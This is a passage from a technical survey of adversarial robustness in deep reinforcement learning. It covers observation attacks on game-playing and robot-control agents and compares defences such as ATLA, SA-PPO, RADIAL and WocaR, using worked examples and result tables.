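Observations cannot help a memoryless agent here, because the attacker could show state 1 at every step. From state 2, only the policy that always stays guarantees 100, since any chance of moving on risks a step without reward. But that policy earns nothing from state 1, where other policies guarantee more than 60. So no memoryless policy is best from every state. Randomness also helps in this task. From state 1, the best deterministic policy guarantees 33.7, while choosing actions by coin toss guarantees 50.

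The memoryless restriction matters because an agent with a record of starting in state 1 and a count of its steps would move on once, then stay, and collect 100 whatever the attacker showed it.

Han and colleagues, who study teams of agents, attribute the problem to requiring one policy to be best from every state. Instead, they average the worst-case return over the possible starting states, and prove that a policy with the highest average always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. In the three-state task, an agent equally likely to start in any state should always stay, which gives an average worst-case return of 66.7. An agent that always starts in state 1 should move on with a probability of about 0.1.

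McMahan and colleagues show that an optimal defence against observation attacks is NP-hard to compute, or even to approximate, because the agent no longer knows which state it is in. If the attacker can alter only states, actions and rewards, an optimal memoryless defence is often computable in polynomial time.

### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

The three-state task is hard because the attacker can make a state look like another that calls for a different action. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, assume instead that the best action in the state shown is always the best action in the true state. They prove that an optimal robust policy then exists and is the same as the ordinary optimal policy.

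In outline, the proof starts from the ordinary optimal policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in the state it sees. By assumption, that action is also best in the true state, so the attack doesn't make the policy choose a worse action. No other policy can have a higher worst-case return, because the attacker can always leave the observations unchanged, and no policy beats the ordinary optimal policy when the observations are accurate.

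The longer version of this work, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), restricts the attacker instead of the environment. In its intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process, or ISA-MDP, the attacker may use only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. The same result holds, and Li and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce natural return.

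Even if the ordinary optimum is robust, ordinary training may not produce a robust agent, because a trained network only approximates the optimal Q-values. Li and colleagues prove that a small average error in these values is not enough for robustness. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the network prefers the wrong action only in strips 0.0001 wide, spaced 0.1 apart. It is then wrong in about 0.1% of states and plays almost perfectly. Yet nearly every state is within 0.05 of a strip, so an attacker with ε = 0.05 can make it choose the wrong action from almost any state. In the example that Li and colleagues analyse, a small maximum error prevents this.

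Training against an attacker does not reliably find the shared optimum either. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, report that it tends to settle on policies that are robust but have low natural returns.

### How restrictive the condition is

Taken literally, the assumption is very strong. If the possible states form one continuous range, a chain of steps shorter than ε connects any two of them, and the assumption implies that the best action is the same along the whole chain. One action would then be best in every state, and the agent would not need to observe the state at all. If the best action does depend on the state, the assumption can hold only when states with different best actions are more than ε apart, much like the gaps between image classes that Yang and colleagues measured. Some video games may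 come close to meeting this condition. When the ball in Pong moves, some pixels change from dark to bright, a far larger change than the usual ε.

Li and colleagues accept that exceptions exist but argue that they are rare. They prove that every exceptional state lies within ε of a tie, where two actions are equally good, or of a point where the optimal Q-values jump. They estimate that exceptional states make up roughly εᵈ of the state space, where d is the number of dimensions. However, their proof of this rate requires continuous Q-values and only finitely many tied states. In two or more dimensions, a finite set of points cannot form a border between two regions, so the proof does not cover the usual case, in which the best action changes across such a border.

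If the states form a square with sides of length 1, and one action is best in the left half and another in the right, the two actions tie at every point on the middle line. With ε = 0.05, the states within ε of that line make up 10% of the square, while those within ε of a single tied point make up at most 1%. In a ten-dimensional cube divided the same way, the states near the boundary still make up 10%, but those near a single tied point make up at most one part in ten billion.

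An agent may also spend much of its time near such a border. For example, a controller balancing a pole pushes left or right depending on which way the pole leans, and a good controller keeps the pole close to upright, where the best action switches. With continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, the best action usually shifts a little with every change of state, so the assumption fails almost everywhere. Li and colleagues' result covers only finite sets of actions.

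One of these failures may do little harm on its own, but repeated failures can do serious harm. If the optimal Q-values vary smoothly, the two actions are almost equally good near a tie, so choosing the wrong one reduces the return only slightly. However, a Q-value assumes optimal actions after the current one, while an attacker can strike again at the next step. For example, a car heading for an obstacle can pass it safely on either side. If an attacker makes the car switch sides at every step, the first switches do almost no harm, but together they can keep it in the middle until it has no room left to turn.

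## Training agents on attacked observations

The most direct way to make an agent robust is to copy PGD training and attack the agent's observations while it learns. A DQN agent stores its past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so attacked frames can go into the buffer. Kos and Song did this for Pong in 2017, using FGSM, and Behzadan and Munir did it for several Atari games in the same year. Behzadan and Munir raised their agent's Pong score under attack from −21 to −5, where the possible scores run from −21 to 21. Pattanaik and colleagues (2018) used a stronger, multi-step attack. It uses the agent's critic, a network that estimates Q-values, to search for the observation that leads to the least valuable action.

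Huan Zhang and colleagues retested this approach in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, attacking the agents during half of the training. The Atari agents used DQN, with ε = 1/255. In the other three tasks, simulated robots earn reward for moving forward, and the agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly. Each cell gives the natural return, then the lowest return under the attacks tested.

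| Task | Ordinary training | Training under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 10.1 / −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 |
| Hopper | 3,168 / 733 | 174 / 42 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 |

Training under attack lowered the natural return on all six tasks and raised the attacked return on none. The training attack's target partly explains the collapse of the three robots, however. PPO's critic estimates only the value of a state, V(s), so the attack searched for the observation with the lowest V. Zhang and colleagues themselves point out that this is the wrong target. V(ŝ) is the value of being in state ŝ, whereas an attacked agent is still in s and only acts as if it were in ŝ.

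In a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, agents trained on critic-based attacks did not collapse. On Hopper, their natural return was 2,755, versus 3,167 for ordinary agents. Under attack, they had a higher return than ordinary agents on two tasks and a lower return on two. The evidence that this kind of training adds little robustness is therefore stronger than the evidence that it ruins the agent.

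### A wrong action is not a low return

A typical PGD attack on an agent maximises the cross-entropy between the agent's action preferences and the action it would have taken without the attack. The attack succeeds if the agent chooses a different action, but Wu and Vorobeychik point out that this action may be nearly as good as the original.

Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 7. PGD may push the agent only to the second action, which seems to reduce its return by just 0.1. An attack that uses the Q-values would push the agent to the third action and reduce its return by 3. But Q-values don't account for later attacks. If the second action leads onto a narrow ledge, where one more false observation makes the agent fall and earn nothing, an attacker who plans ahead would choose that action, and the agent would lose all 10. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues,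 2021) calls attacks that treat each step separately "myopic", and *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of gradient attacks.

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning can lower an agent's return far more than PGD does. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, attacked ordinary agents that had to reach a goal on a small map while avoiding bombs. Ten-step PGD changed the agents' preferred action in 28% of the states they visited, but lowered their average return only from 4.08 to 4.06. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, with the same ε, lowered it to −18.1.

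Weak attacks can even raise the return. In the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, one robust agent for Ant, a four-legged robot, earned 4,292 without an attack, 4,805 under the critic-based attack and 4,986 under random noise. These are averages over 50 episodes with standard errors of roughly 20 to 65, so chance does not explain the increase. The agent's policy was probably not optimal, so an altered observation could improve an action by accident. Image classifiers have no close equivalent, because the loss that PGD is designed to raise can be measured directly. For an agent, the loss at one step is only a stand-in for the return, and the return under such an attack may be far above the worst-case return.

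### Learning the attacker along with the agent

Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, so the trainer can train an attacker too. Pinto and colleagues had already trained an agent and an adversary together in 2017, in robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), but their adversary acts on the environment. It might push a robot's leg while the agent still sees the true state. RARL aims to make the agent robust to changes in physical conditions, such as mass or friction. If the RARL adversary is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, a much easier problem than a fixed observation attack.

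Zhang and colleagues' alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) jointly trains an agent and an attacker that perturbs the agent's observations. The attacker is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the algorithm clips to the allowed range. In each round, the algorithm updates the agent against the current attacker, then updates the attacker against the new agent, using PPO for both. The attacker needs no gradients from the agent.

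Against ordinary agents, the learned attack was stronger than any earlier one. It cut Ant's return from 5,687 to −872, while the best earlier attack cut it to 268. A negative return means the robot walked the wrong way.

Even an optimal policy can fail under attack if it has no memory, as in the three-state task. Zhang and colleagues found the same on a small grid with traps, but a controller with eight memory states, computed against one fixed attacker, earned almost the full reward there. They therefore also trained agents with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

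The table gives results for four robots. SA-PPO is PPO with a penalty on how much an attack can change the agent's actions. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness, which they attacked with hundreds of adversaries. Each cell gives the agent's natural return, then its lowest return under attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
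|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

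ATLA improved on ordinary PPO on all four tasks, but without memory it was less robust than SA-PPO on all of them. (The paper's text describes it as better than SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but the returns in its table contradict this.) Memory alone did not help much, since ordinary LSTM agents still had negative returns under attack on Ant and HalfCheetah. The best results came from combining a learned attacker, memory and the penalty. The penalty matters most on Ant, where the attacker can alter 111 state variables, compared with 11 on Hopper.

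### Searching over actions instead of pixels

An ATLA attacker has to output a change to every number the agent observes, which is impractical for Atari's thousands of pixels. Sun and colleagues avoid this by having the attacker search over changes to the agent's action probabilities, since an observation attack matters only through its effect on them. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so the attacker searches over at most 18 numbers.

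Their attack, PA-AD, splits the work between a "director" and an "actor". At each step:

1. The director, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, looks at the true state and picks a direction in which to push the agent's action probabilities.
2. The actor uses the agent's gradients to find an allowed perturbation that pushes them as far as possible in that direction.
3. The agent acts on the altered observation, and the director receives the negative of the agent's reward.

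Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always pushes the policy as far as the perturbation set allows in some direction. The director therefore only has to learn which direction to push, and the actor finds the perturbation that pushes the policy furthest that way. The attack is guaranteed to be optimal only if the director chooses the best directions and the actor solves its problem exactly. In practice, the actor may only approximate the solution with a single FGSM step, and *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* acknowledges that deep reinforcement learning may not find the best director.

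PA-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training this attacker, as ATLA does. Its advantages should be greatest for image observations, but the most thorough comparison of the two uses robots with few state variables. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that comparison and also proposes a method that needs no attacker during training.

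### Estimating the attacked return from ordinary episodes

Advis, a method by Andam and colleagues, starts from proved bounds on the policy's output, like those used in certified training. The bounds show how far an attack could change the probability of each action in an ordinary episode. Advis uses the lowest probability within these bounds for actions that turned out better than average and the highest for the others. It then reweights the episodes as if the agent had acted with these probabilities, a technique called importance sampling.

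For example, suppose an agent takes a good action, worth 10, with probability 0.8 and a bad action, worth 0, with probability 0.2. Its expected return is 8. If an attack can lower the probability of the good action to 0.4, Advis gives episodes with that action a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the estimated return under attack is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4. Over several steps, the weights multiply, so the estimate accounts for repeated attacks. The training loss rewards a high estimate or penalises the gap between the estimate and the natural return.

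Multiplying the weights also makes the estimate unstable. In the example, the bad action has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, so ten bad actions in a row would have a combined weight of 59,049. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each episode, normalise the weights and raise ε gradually.

Each agent was tested against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in earlier work. The table gives each agent's natural return, then its lowest return under any attack. All the agents are small networks without memory. ATLA and PA-ATLA do not include the penalty.

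| Task | ATLA | PA-ATLA | Penalty only | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,401 / 343 | 4,294 / 1,934 | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,781 / 4,111 |
| Hopper | 3,261 / 869 | 3,106 / 615 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,600 / 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 6,132 / 222 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 6,129 / 401 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| Training time on HalfCheetah (PPO = 1) | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Advis has the highest attacked return on every task but loses a good deal of natural return on Hopper and Walker2d. On Walker2d, the penalty does better than Advis when the average covers more than the worst 2% of attackers. PA-ATLA beats ATLA on two of the three tasks but takes almost twice as long to train.

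ATLA's figures are much worse here than in 2021, when its attacked return was 2,170 on HalfCheetah and 2,213 on Walker2d. The simulator version and training settings differ, so the number of attackers may not explain the whole drop. But Andam and colleagues found that the attacker settings that worked best against one defence rarely worked best against another. A small set of attackers can therefore make an agent look much more robust than it is. The evaluation by Andam and colleagues took about 8,300 processor-hours per task.

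Their results also show that attackers that plan ahead are not always the strongest. Across six training methods and three tasks, Robust Sarsa was the strongest attack in ten of the 18 cases, the ATLA attacker in seven, and PA-AD in one. Robust Sarsa, which comes from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, first learns Q-values for the trained agent, with a penalty that keeps them smooth, and then uses gradient steps to find the observation that leads to the worst action. It attacks each step separately, but its Q-values include future reward. An attacker that learns a whole policy should do at least as well in theory, but it is evidently harder to train.

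### How strong the attack should be during training

An attack that always succeeds gives the agent nothing to learn from, because every action earns the same low reward. Wu and Vorobeychik therefore use a curriculum, in which ε rises in small steps. Training only one copy of the agent at each step works badly, because one failed run spoils all the later ones. Their bootstrapped curriculum trains several copies at each ε, keeps the best and starts the next step from it. One version also skips values of ε at which the agent already resists attacks.

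The algorithm chooses the copy with the highest score, which is the natural return plus the average of the attacked returns at the current and previous ε. Wu and Vorobeychik found that copies with high natural returns were more stable in later steps. The attack is a single FGSM step from a random start, aimed at the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. The algorithm stores each perturbation in the replay buffer to avoid recomputing it.

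The loss mixes the ordinary DQN loss with an attacked version. The attacked version compares the Q-value of the action the agent took, computed at the altered observation, with the usual training target. The other actions have no reward to learn from, so for them it penalises any change in the Q-value between the true and the altered observation.

The table gives returns under the strongest of four attacks, at the largest ε for each game.

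| Training | Pong, 25/255 | Freeway, 20/255 | BankHeist, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training at a fixed ε | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Simple curriculum | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped curriculum | 21.0 | 17.4 | 251 |
| Bootstrapped curriculum with skipping | 20.9 | 20.8 | 587 |

Agents achieved a perfect Pong score under perturbations of 25/255, a tenth of the brightness range, and natural returns hardly fell. Fixed-ε training did help against smaller perturbations, raising the attacked RoadRunner score from 0 to 20,160 at 5/255. This suggests that the early failures were partly due to poorly aimed attacks.

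However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the curriculum. The bootstrapped versions started from an agent that another method had already made robust to 3/255, while the fixed-ε agent and the simple curriculum started from an ordinary DQN. Each run takes 4.5 million frames, and going from 3/255 to 25/255 in steps of 1/255 takes at least 22 runs unless the algorithm skips some. All four test attacks also treat each step separately, so the table doesn't show how these agents would perform against a learned attacker.

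A curriculum uses the same ε everywhere in an episode. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue that the right attack strength depends on the state. An agent can recover from large errors in open country but not on a narrow bridge. If the only route to the goal crosses the bridge, a strong attack there makes the task impossible, and the agent learns to stay away from the goal.

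They limit the attacker by the return it leaves within reach. An attack is α-reward-preserving if, in every state and for every action, an agent that had adapted to the attack could still obtain at least

worst-case return + α · (natural return − worst-case return).

Suppose a risky route is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, while a safe route is worth 90 and 50. With α = 0.6, the limits are 68 for the risky route and 74 for the safe one. If the attacker reaches these limits, the agent learns to take the safe route. With α = 0.9, the limits are 92 and 86, so the risky route remains the better choice. A smaller α therefore favours caution over natural return.

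Nobody can compute these returns exactly for a deep network, so Schott and colleagues train a critic to predict the return for each state and attack strength, using a slowly updated copy of the agent as the reference. At each step, the method tries 40 strengths and finds the largest one at which the predicted return is still high enough. It then draws the actual strength at random, mostly below that value, so that the critic also trains on other strengths. A standard gradient attack sets the direction of the perturbation.

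On HalfCheetah, agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Agents trained at strengths drawn uniformly at random were robust across a wider range. The reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 earned more than the agents trained at random strengths at every strength tested, including zero. This fits the argument, but the evidence comes from one task and three random seeds, after 30 million steps of extra training. Schott and colleagues also chose the best α using the same kind of test that they report, and they did not test the agents against learned attackers.

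### Robust training or a cautious rule

All these methods try to make the trained network itself robust. Venkatesh and colleagues asked whether training on attacked observations does that at all for Q-learning. They started from pessimistic Q-learning, an earlier method in which the agent tracks every state that could be the true one, given its observations and actions so far. For each action, the agent finds the lowest Q-value among those states, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. The method uses this rule to collect data, to compute training targets and to act after training.

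Their variant, PB-GT, uses the cautious rule only to collect data under attack. It learns from the ordinary Q-learning target, computed from the true states, and after training it takes the action with the highest Q-value for the state it observes. They tested the Q-values from each kind of training with both ways of acting, on a grid of 25 cells where each step subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the goal adds 10. The last column gives the average, over 500 seeds, of the lowest return under 21 learned attackers or no attack.

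| Training | Rule after training | Natural return | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | highest Q-value | 7.4 | −969 |
| PB-GT | highest Q-value | 7.5 | −950 |
| PB-GT | cautious | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | highest Q-value | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | cautious | −687 | −744 |

PB-GT agents are almost as easy to defeat as ordinary ones. This makes sense because the attack changes which states the agent visits but not the target it learns from, so with enough data PB-GT should learn the same Q-values as ordinary training. Most of the protection comes from the cautious rule, but on this grid the rule harms performance without an attack far too much. A single cell of uncertainty is large on such a small map, and about 70% of the cautious agents' unattacked episodes reached the 1,000-step limit.

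The cautious rule did better on a continuous version of the map with a smaller ε. Its natural return was 3.7, and its return under learned attackers was 1.3. The corresponding returns were 4.1 and −18.1 for ordinary agents and 4.6 and −14.1 for PB-GT agents. But the cautious agent needed an exact model of the environment's dynamics to track the possible states, and most applications lack one. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, PB-GT did worse than ordinary training. Under random noise, ordinary agents averaged 291 steps, PB-GT agents 131 and cautious agents 484.

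## Training agents with proved bounds

Training on proved bounds is computationally feasible for most agents because the networks that play Atari games or control simulated robots are small. The harder problem is choosing what to bound. A classifier has a fixed label for each training input, so it is enough to prove that the label keeps the highest score, but an agent has only its own estimates of which action is best. In a DQN, those estimates also feed into the training targets, so a loss that distorts them to improve robustness can harm later learning.

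### A robust student

Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem with RS-DQN, a method that uses two networks. A Q-network learns Q-values in the usual way, and a student network of the same design learns to choose the action that the Q-network rates highest. Only the student plays the game, and only the student is trained with the robust loss. The student's actions still determine which experience the Q-network learns from, but with enough random exploration the Q-values should approach the correct ones whatever the student learns.

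The Q-network's preferred action acts as a label, so the student can use defences designed for classifiers. Fischer and colleagues tried PGD training and interval bounds. In the interval version, the loss shifts gradually from ordinary cross-entropy to an upper-bound loss while ε rises from 0 to 1/255. The table gives that version's natural returns. It also gives the largest ε at which intervals prove that the student's action cannot change, averaged over the frames of 15 games.

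| Game | Ordinary DQN | RS-DQN | Average certified ε of RS-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 32.5 | 2.0/255 |
| BankHeist | 222 | 154 | 1.4/255 |
| Pong | 20.2 | 5.1 | 1.1/255 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 90.5 | 1.4/255 |
| RoadRunner | 9,407 | 5,167 | 1.2/255 |

For ordinary agents, the average certified ε was practically zero. An average above 1/255 doesn't mean that every frame is certified at 1/255, and the robust agents lost much of their return on Pong and RoadRunner. The ordinary agents were also weak compared with those in later papers, which scored above 1,300 on BankHeist and above 43,000 on RoadRunner. When those papers include RS-DQN, they quote its PGD version, which scored 19.7 on Pong, so those comparisons give little evidence about its interval version.

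### Penalising a change of action

SA-DQN and SA-PPO, the methods in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, use one network and add a penalty to its ordinary loss. For SA-DQN, let a* be the action with the highest Q-value at the true state s. The penalty is the larger of −c and

max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*),

where c is a small positive constant. The formula finds the observation at which some other action comes closest to overtaking a*, or overtakes it by most. If c is 1 and an attack can cut the lead of a* from 3 to 0.4, the penalty is −0.4, and training pushes the lead up. Once a* leads by at least 1 at every allowed observation, the penalty stays at −1 and has no further effect.

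SA-PPO handles continuous actions. Its network outputs a mean μᵢ for each coordinate of the action, and the agent draws the action from a normal distribution around these means, with standard deviations σᵢ that do not depend on the state. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action distributions at s and ŝ then becomes a scaled squared distance, which gives the penalty

½ · max over ŝ in B(s) of the sum over i of (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))²/σᵢ².

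As with TRADES, the gradient is zero at the unaltered input, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each step of the attack.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the maximum in each penalty with both a gradient attack and a convex relaxation, which allows a direct comparison of lower and upper bounds that is rare in reinforcement learning. The first number in each cell is the natural return. The second is the return under ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255 for the games, or the lowest return under five attacks for the robots.

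| Task | Penalty from an attack | Penalty from a proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 |
| Hopper | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The proved bound did better on three of the games, and the attack did better on all three robots. The robot results come from one agent per method, and agents trained with identical settings vary widely, so chance may explain part of the difference on the robots. Under attack, both penalties beat ordinary PPO, whose returns were all below 1,000. On Humanoid, which has 376 state variables and is hard to learn, both penalties also raised the natural return, from 5,271 to more than 6,400.

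Only training on the proved bound produced agents with certificates, which are a verifier's proofs that no perturbation would change the action at a given step. In test games at ε = 1/255, these agents had certificates for 100% of steps on Pong and Freeway, 98% on BankHeist and 48% on RoadRunner. Agents trained with the attack-based penalty had none in any game.

### RADIAL and the cost of a wrong action

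SA-DQN treats every change of action as equally bad and requires the same margin everywhere. If two actions have Q-values of 10 and 9.9, a required lead of 1 forces the network to report a difference that does not exist. RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, takes the cost of the wrong action into account. Its loss is

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (adversarial loss),

where κ is 0.8 for DQN agents. RADIAL gets its limits on the Q-values from interval bound propagation. It uses a common type of DQN that computes each Q-value as the value of the state plus the relative advantage of the action. Only the advantages affect which action wins, so RADIAL bounds those and leaves the state's value at its clean estimate.

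Oikarinen and colleagues tried two adversarial losses. One is a strict upper bound on the DQN loss under attack. If the Q-value of the action taken can lie anywhere in an interval, its squared difference from the training target is largest at one end, so the strict loss uses that end. The other actions have no target, so for each of them the loss adds the squared distance from the clean Q-value to the farther end of its interval.

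The other loss penalises overlap between the intervals of different actions. Let a be the action taken, let b be another action, and let lead(b) be Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), or zero if that is negative. The overlap loss is

sum over b of lead(b) · max(0, upper limit of Q(s, b) − lower limit of Q(s, a) + 0.5 · lead(b)).

Suppose the action taken has a Q-value of 10 and a lower limit of 9. A second action has a Q-value of 9.9 and an upper limit of 10.8. The intervals overlap by 1.8, but the Q-values differ by only 0.1, so this action adds 0.1 × (1.8 + 0.05) = 0.185 to the loss. A third action has a Q-value of 7 and an upper limit of 9.5. The overlap is only 0.5, but the Q-values differ by 3, so this action adds 3 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 6. Training therefore works mainly to keep the agent from choosing the third action, which would be a much worse mistake than choosing the second.

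The overlap loss also adds nothing for an action whose interval is already far enough below that of the action taken. If the third action's interval ran from 4.5 to 7.5, its upper limit would be 1.5 below the lower limit of the action taken, so it would add nothing to the overlap loss. The strict loss would still add (7 − 4.5)² = 6.25, and training would keep narrowing an interval that cannot affect the agent's choice. This is probably why the overlap loss worked better in every game. On RoadRunner, the agent trained on the strict loss scored 40,815 without an attack but only 4,240 at ε = 1/255. On Pong, it averaged 9.9 without an attack, compared with a perfect 21 for the agent trained on the overlap loss.

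The table gives RoadRunner returns under ten-step PGD. The A3C algorithm learns action probabilities directly, using many copies of the game in parallel. All the robust agents trained with ε = 1/255.

| Agent | Natural | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RADIAL with DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
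| Ordinary A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |
| RADIAL with A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 |

RADIAL barely lowered the natural return here and remained robust to perturbations five times as large as those in training. Training took 17 hours, including the initial ordinary training, compared with 35 for SA-DQN. However, the result depends heavily on the margin. Changing the factor in the overlap loss from 0.5 to 0.25 lowered the natural return on RoadRunner to 20,385, and changing it to 0.75 lowered the return to 4,870.

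A3C resisted small attacks even without robust training. On BankHeist it lost less than 1% of its return under attacks of size 1/255, and on Pong it played perfectly at 3/255. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their A3C network contained max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values and so hide many small changes. A3C also acts more randomly during training, so it learns to recover from occasional wrong moves. Some of the robustness that papers credit to a defence may therefore come from the network's design or the learning algorithm.

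For continuous actions, the network has no separate output for each action, so there are no intervals to keep apart. RADIAL instead uses a strict upper bound on the PPO loss. To compute it, RADIAL takes the proved lower bound on the probability of each action that turned out better than expected, and the proved upper bound for the others. Advis later chose between the bounds in the same way when it reweighted episodes.

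RADIAL's effect on natural return varied between tasks. On HalfCheetah, its natural return was 4,724, compared with 5,566 for ordinary PPO. Under an attack that pushes the action as far as possible from the original, ordinary PPO still had the higher return at ε = 0.075 (5,179 against 4,480) and did worse only at ε = 0.15 (1,484 against 4,009). On Walker2d and Hopper, RADIAL had the higher natural return.

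Oikarinen and colleagues also tested RADIAL on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. On Fruitbot levels not seen in training, ordinary PPO's return fell from 26.1 to 8.5 under PGD at 5/255, while RADIAL's stayed at about 26, so its robustness carried over to new levels. On the training levels of another game, Jumper, RADIAL lowered the natural return from 8.7 to 6.6.

### The greedy worst-case reward

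A high share of certified actions does not guarantee a high return, because one early mistake can lead the agent to different states. Finding the worst return that the bounds allow requires following every action that might occur at every uncertified step. With 20 such steps and three possible actions at each, the search covers 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, episodes. Oikarinen and colleagues call the lowest return in this search the absolute worst-case reward. If the policy and the environment are deterministic, no attack can push the return below it.

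The greedy worst-case reward approximates the worst-case reward by following a single path. At each step, the test computes upper and lower bounds on every action's Q-value and lists the actions an attack might be able to cause, which are those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. The agent then takes the listed action with the lowest clean Q-value, and the test adds up the rewards. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the episode.

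The greedy result is not a guarantee, because the action that looks worst now may not start the worst path. It can also be too pessimistic, because loose intervals may include actions that no perturbation can cause. Oikarinen and colleagues compared it with the full search on the first 80 frames of Freeway. The two agreed on every episode at three values of ε, and on 37 of 40 episodes at two others. The greedy result was too optimistic for the remaining three episodes.

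On RoadRunner at 1/255, SA-DQN had a greedy worst-case reward of 0, although it scored 44,300 under PGD and verifiers could certify 60% of its actions. RADIAL scored 45,770. On Pong, verifiers could certify all of SA-DQN's actions and 89% of RADIAL's, but both had a greedy worst-case reward of 21, so RADIAL's uncertified actions evidently did not lower its score.

### Bounding the long-run value

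RADIAL weighs mistakes by their Q-values, but those values assume that no attack follows. Liang, Sun and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give the example of an agent walking home past a bomb. Its network may change its actions only slightly under attack, but next to the bomb a slight change is enough. A safer agent would take another route. Their method, WocaR (2022), therefore learns an additional value W(s, a), which estimates the return if an attacker interferes at every later step:

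W(s, a) = r + γ · expected minimum of W(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that an attack could cause in s′.

Suppose the first step on the short route leads to a state where the agent, under attack, might either walk on (worth 10) or walk into the bomb (worth −50). With no discounting and no reward for the step itself, the step's Q-value is 10 but its W is −50. The first step on a longer route, where attacks can cause only small detours, might have a Q-value of 8 and a W of 6. WocaR trains the policy to choose actions with both a high Q-value and a high W, using a coefficient to set the balance, so the policy can learn to take the longer route.

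Convex relaxation gives the set of possible actions. This set may include actions that no attack can cause, so the solution of the equation is a lower bound on the worst-case return. In practice, a neural network learns W from stored experience, so the learned W is an estimate, not a certificate. The method needs no trained attacker and no extra steps in the environment.

Like SA-PPO, WocaR also penalises changes in the policy's output, but it weights each state by the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values. In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is near the agent's paddle and low when it is far away. Removing the weight made the agents less robust on HalfCheetah, and adding it to SA-PPO made that method more robust.

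Liang and colleagues tested the three DQN methods with ten-step PGD and with PA-AD, the attack with a director trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives returns at ε = 3/255, first under PGD and then under PA-AD.

| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 18.7 | 21.0 / 13.2 | 21.0 / 19.7 |
| Freeway | 30.0 / 9.5 | 33.2 / 10.8 | 31.4 / 12.3 |
| BankHeist | 1,176 / 489 | 1,176 / 508 | 1,214 / 754 |
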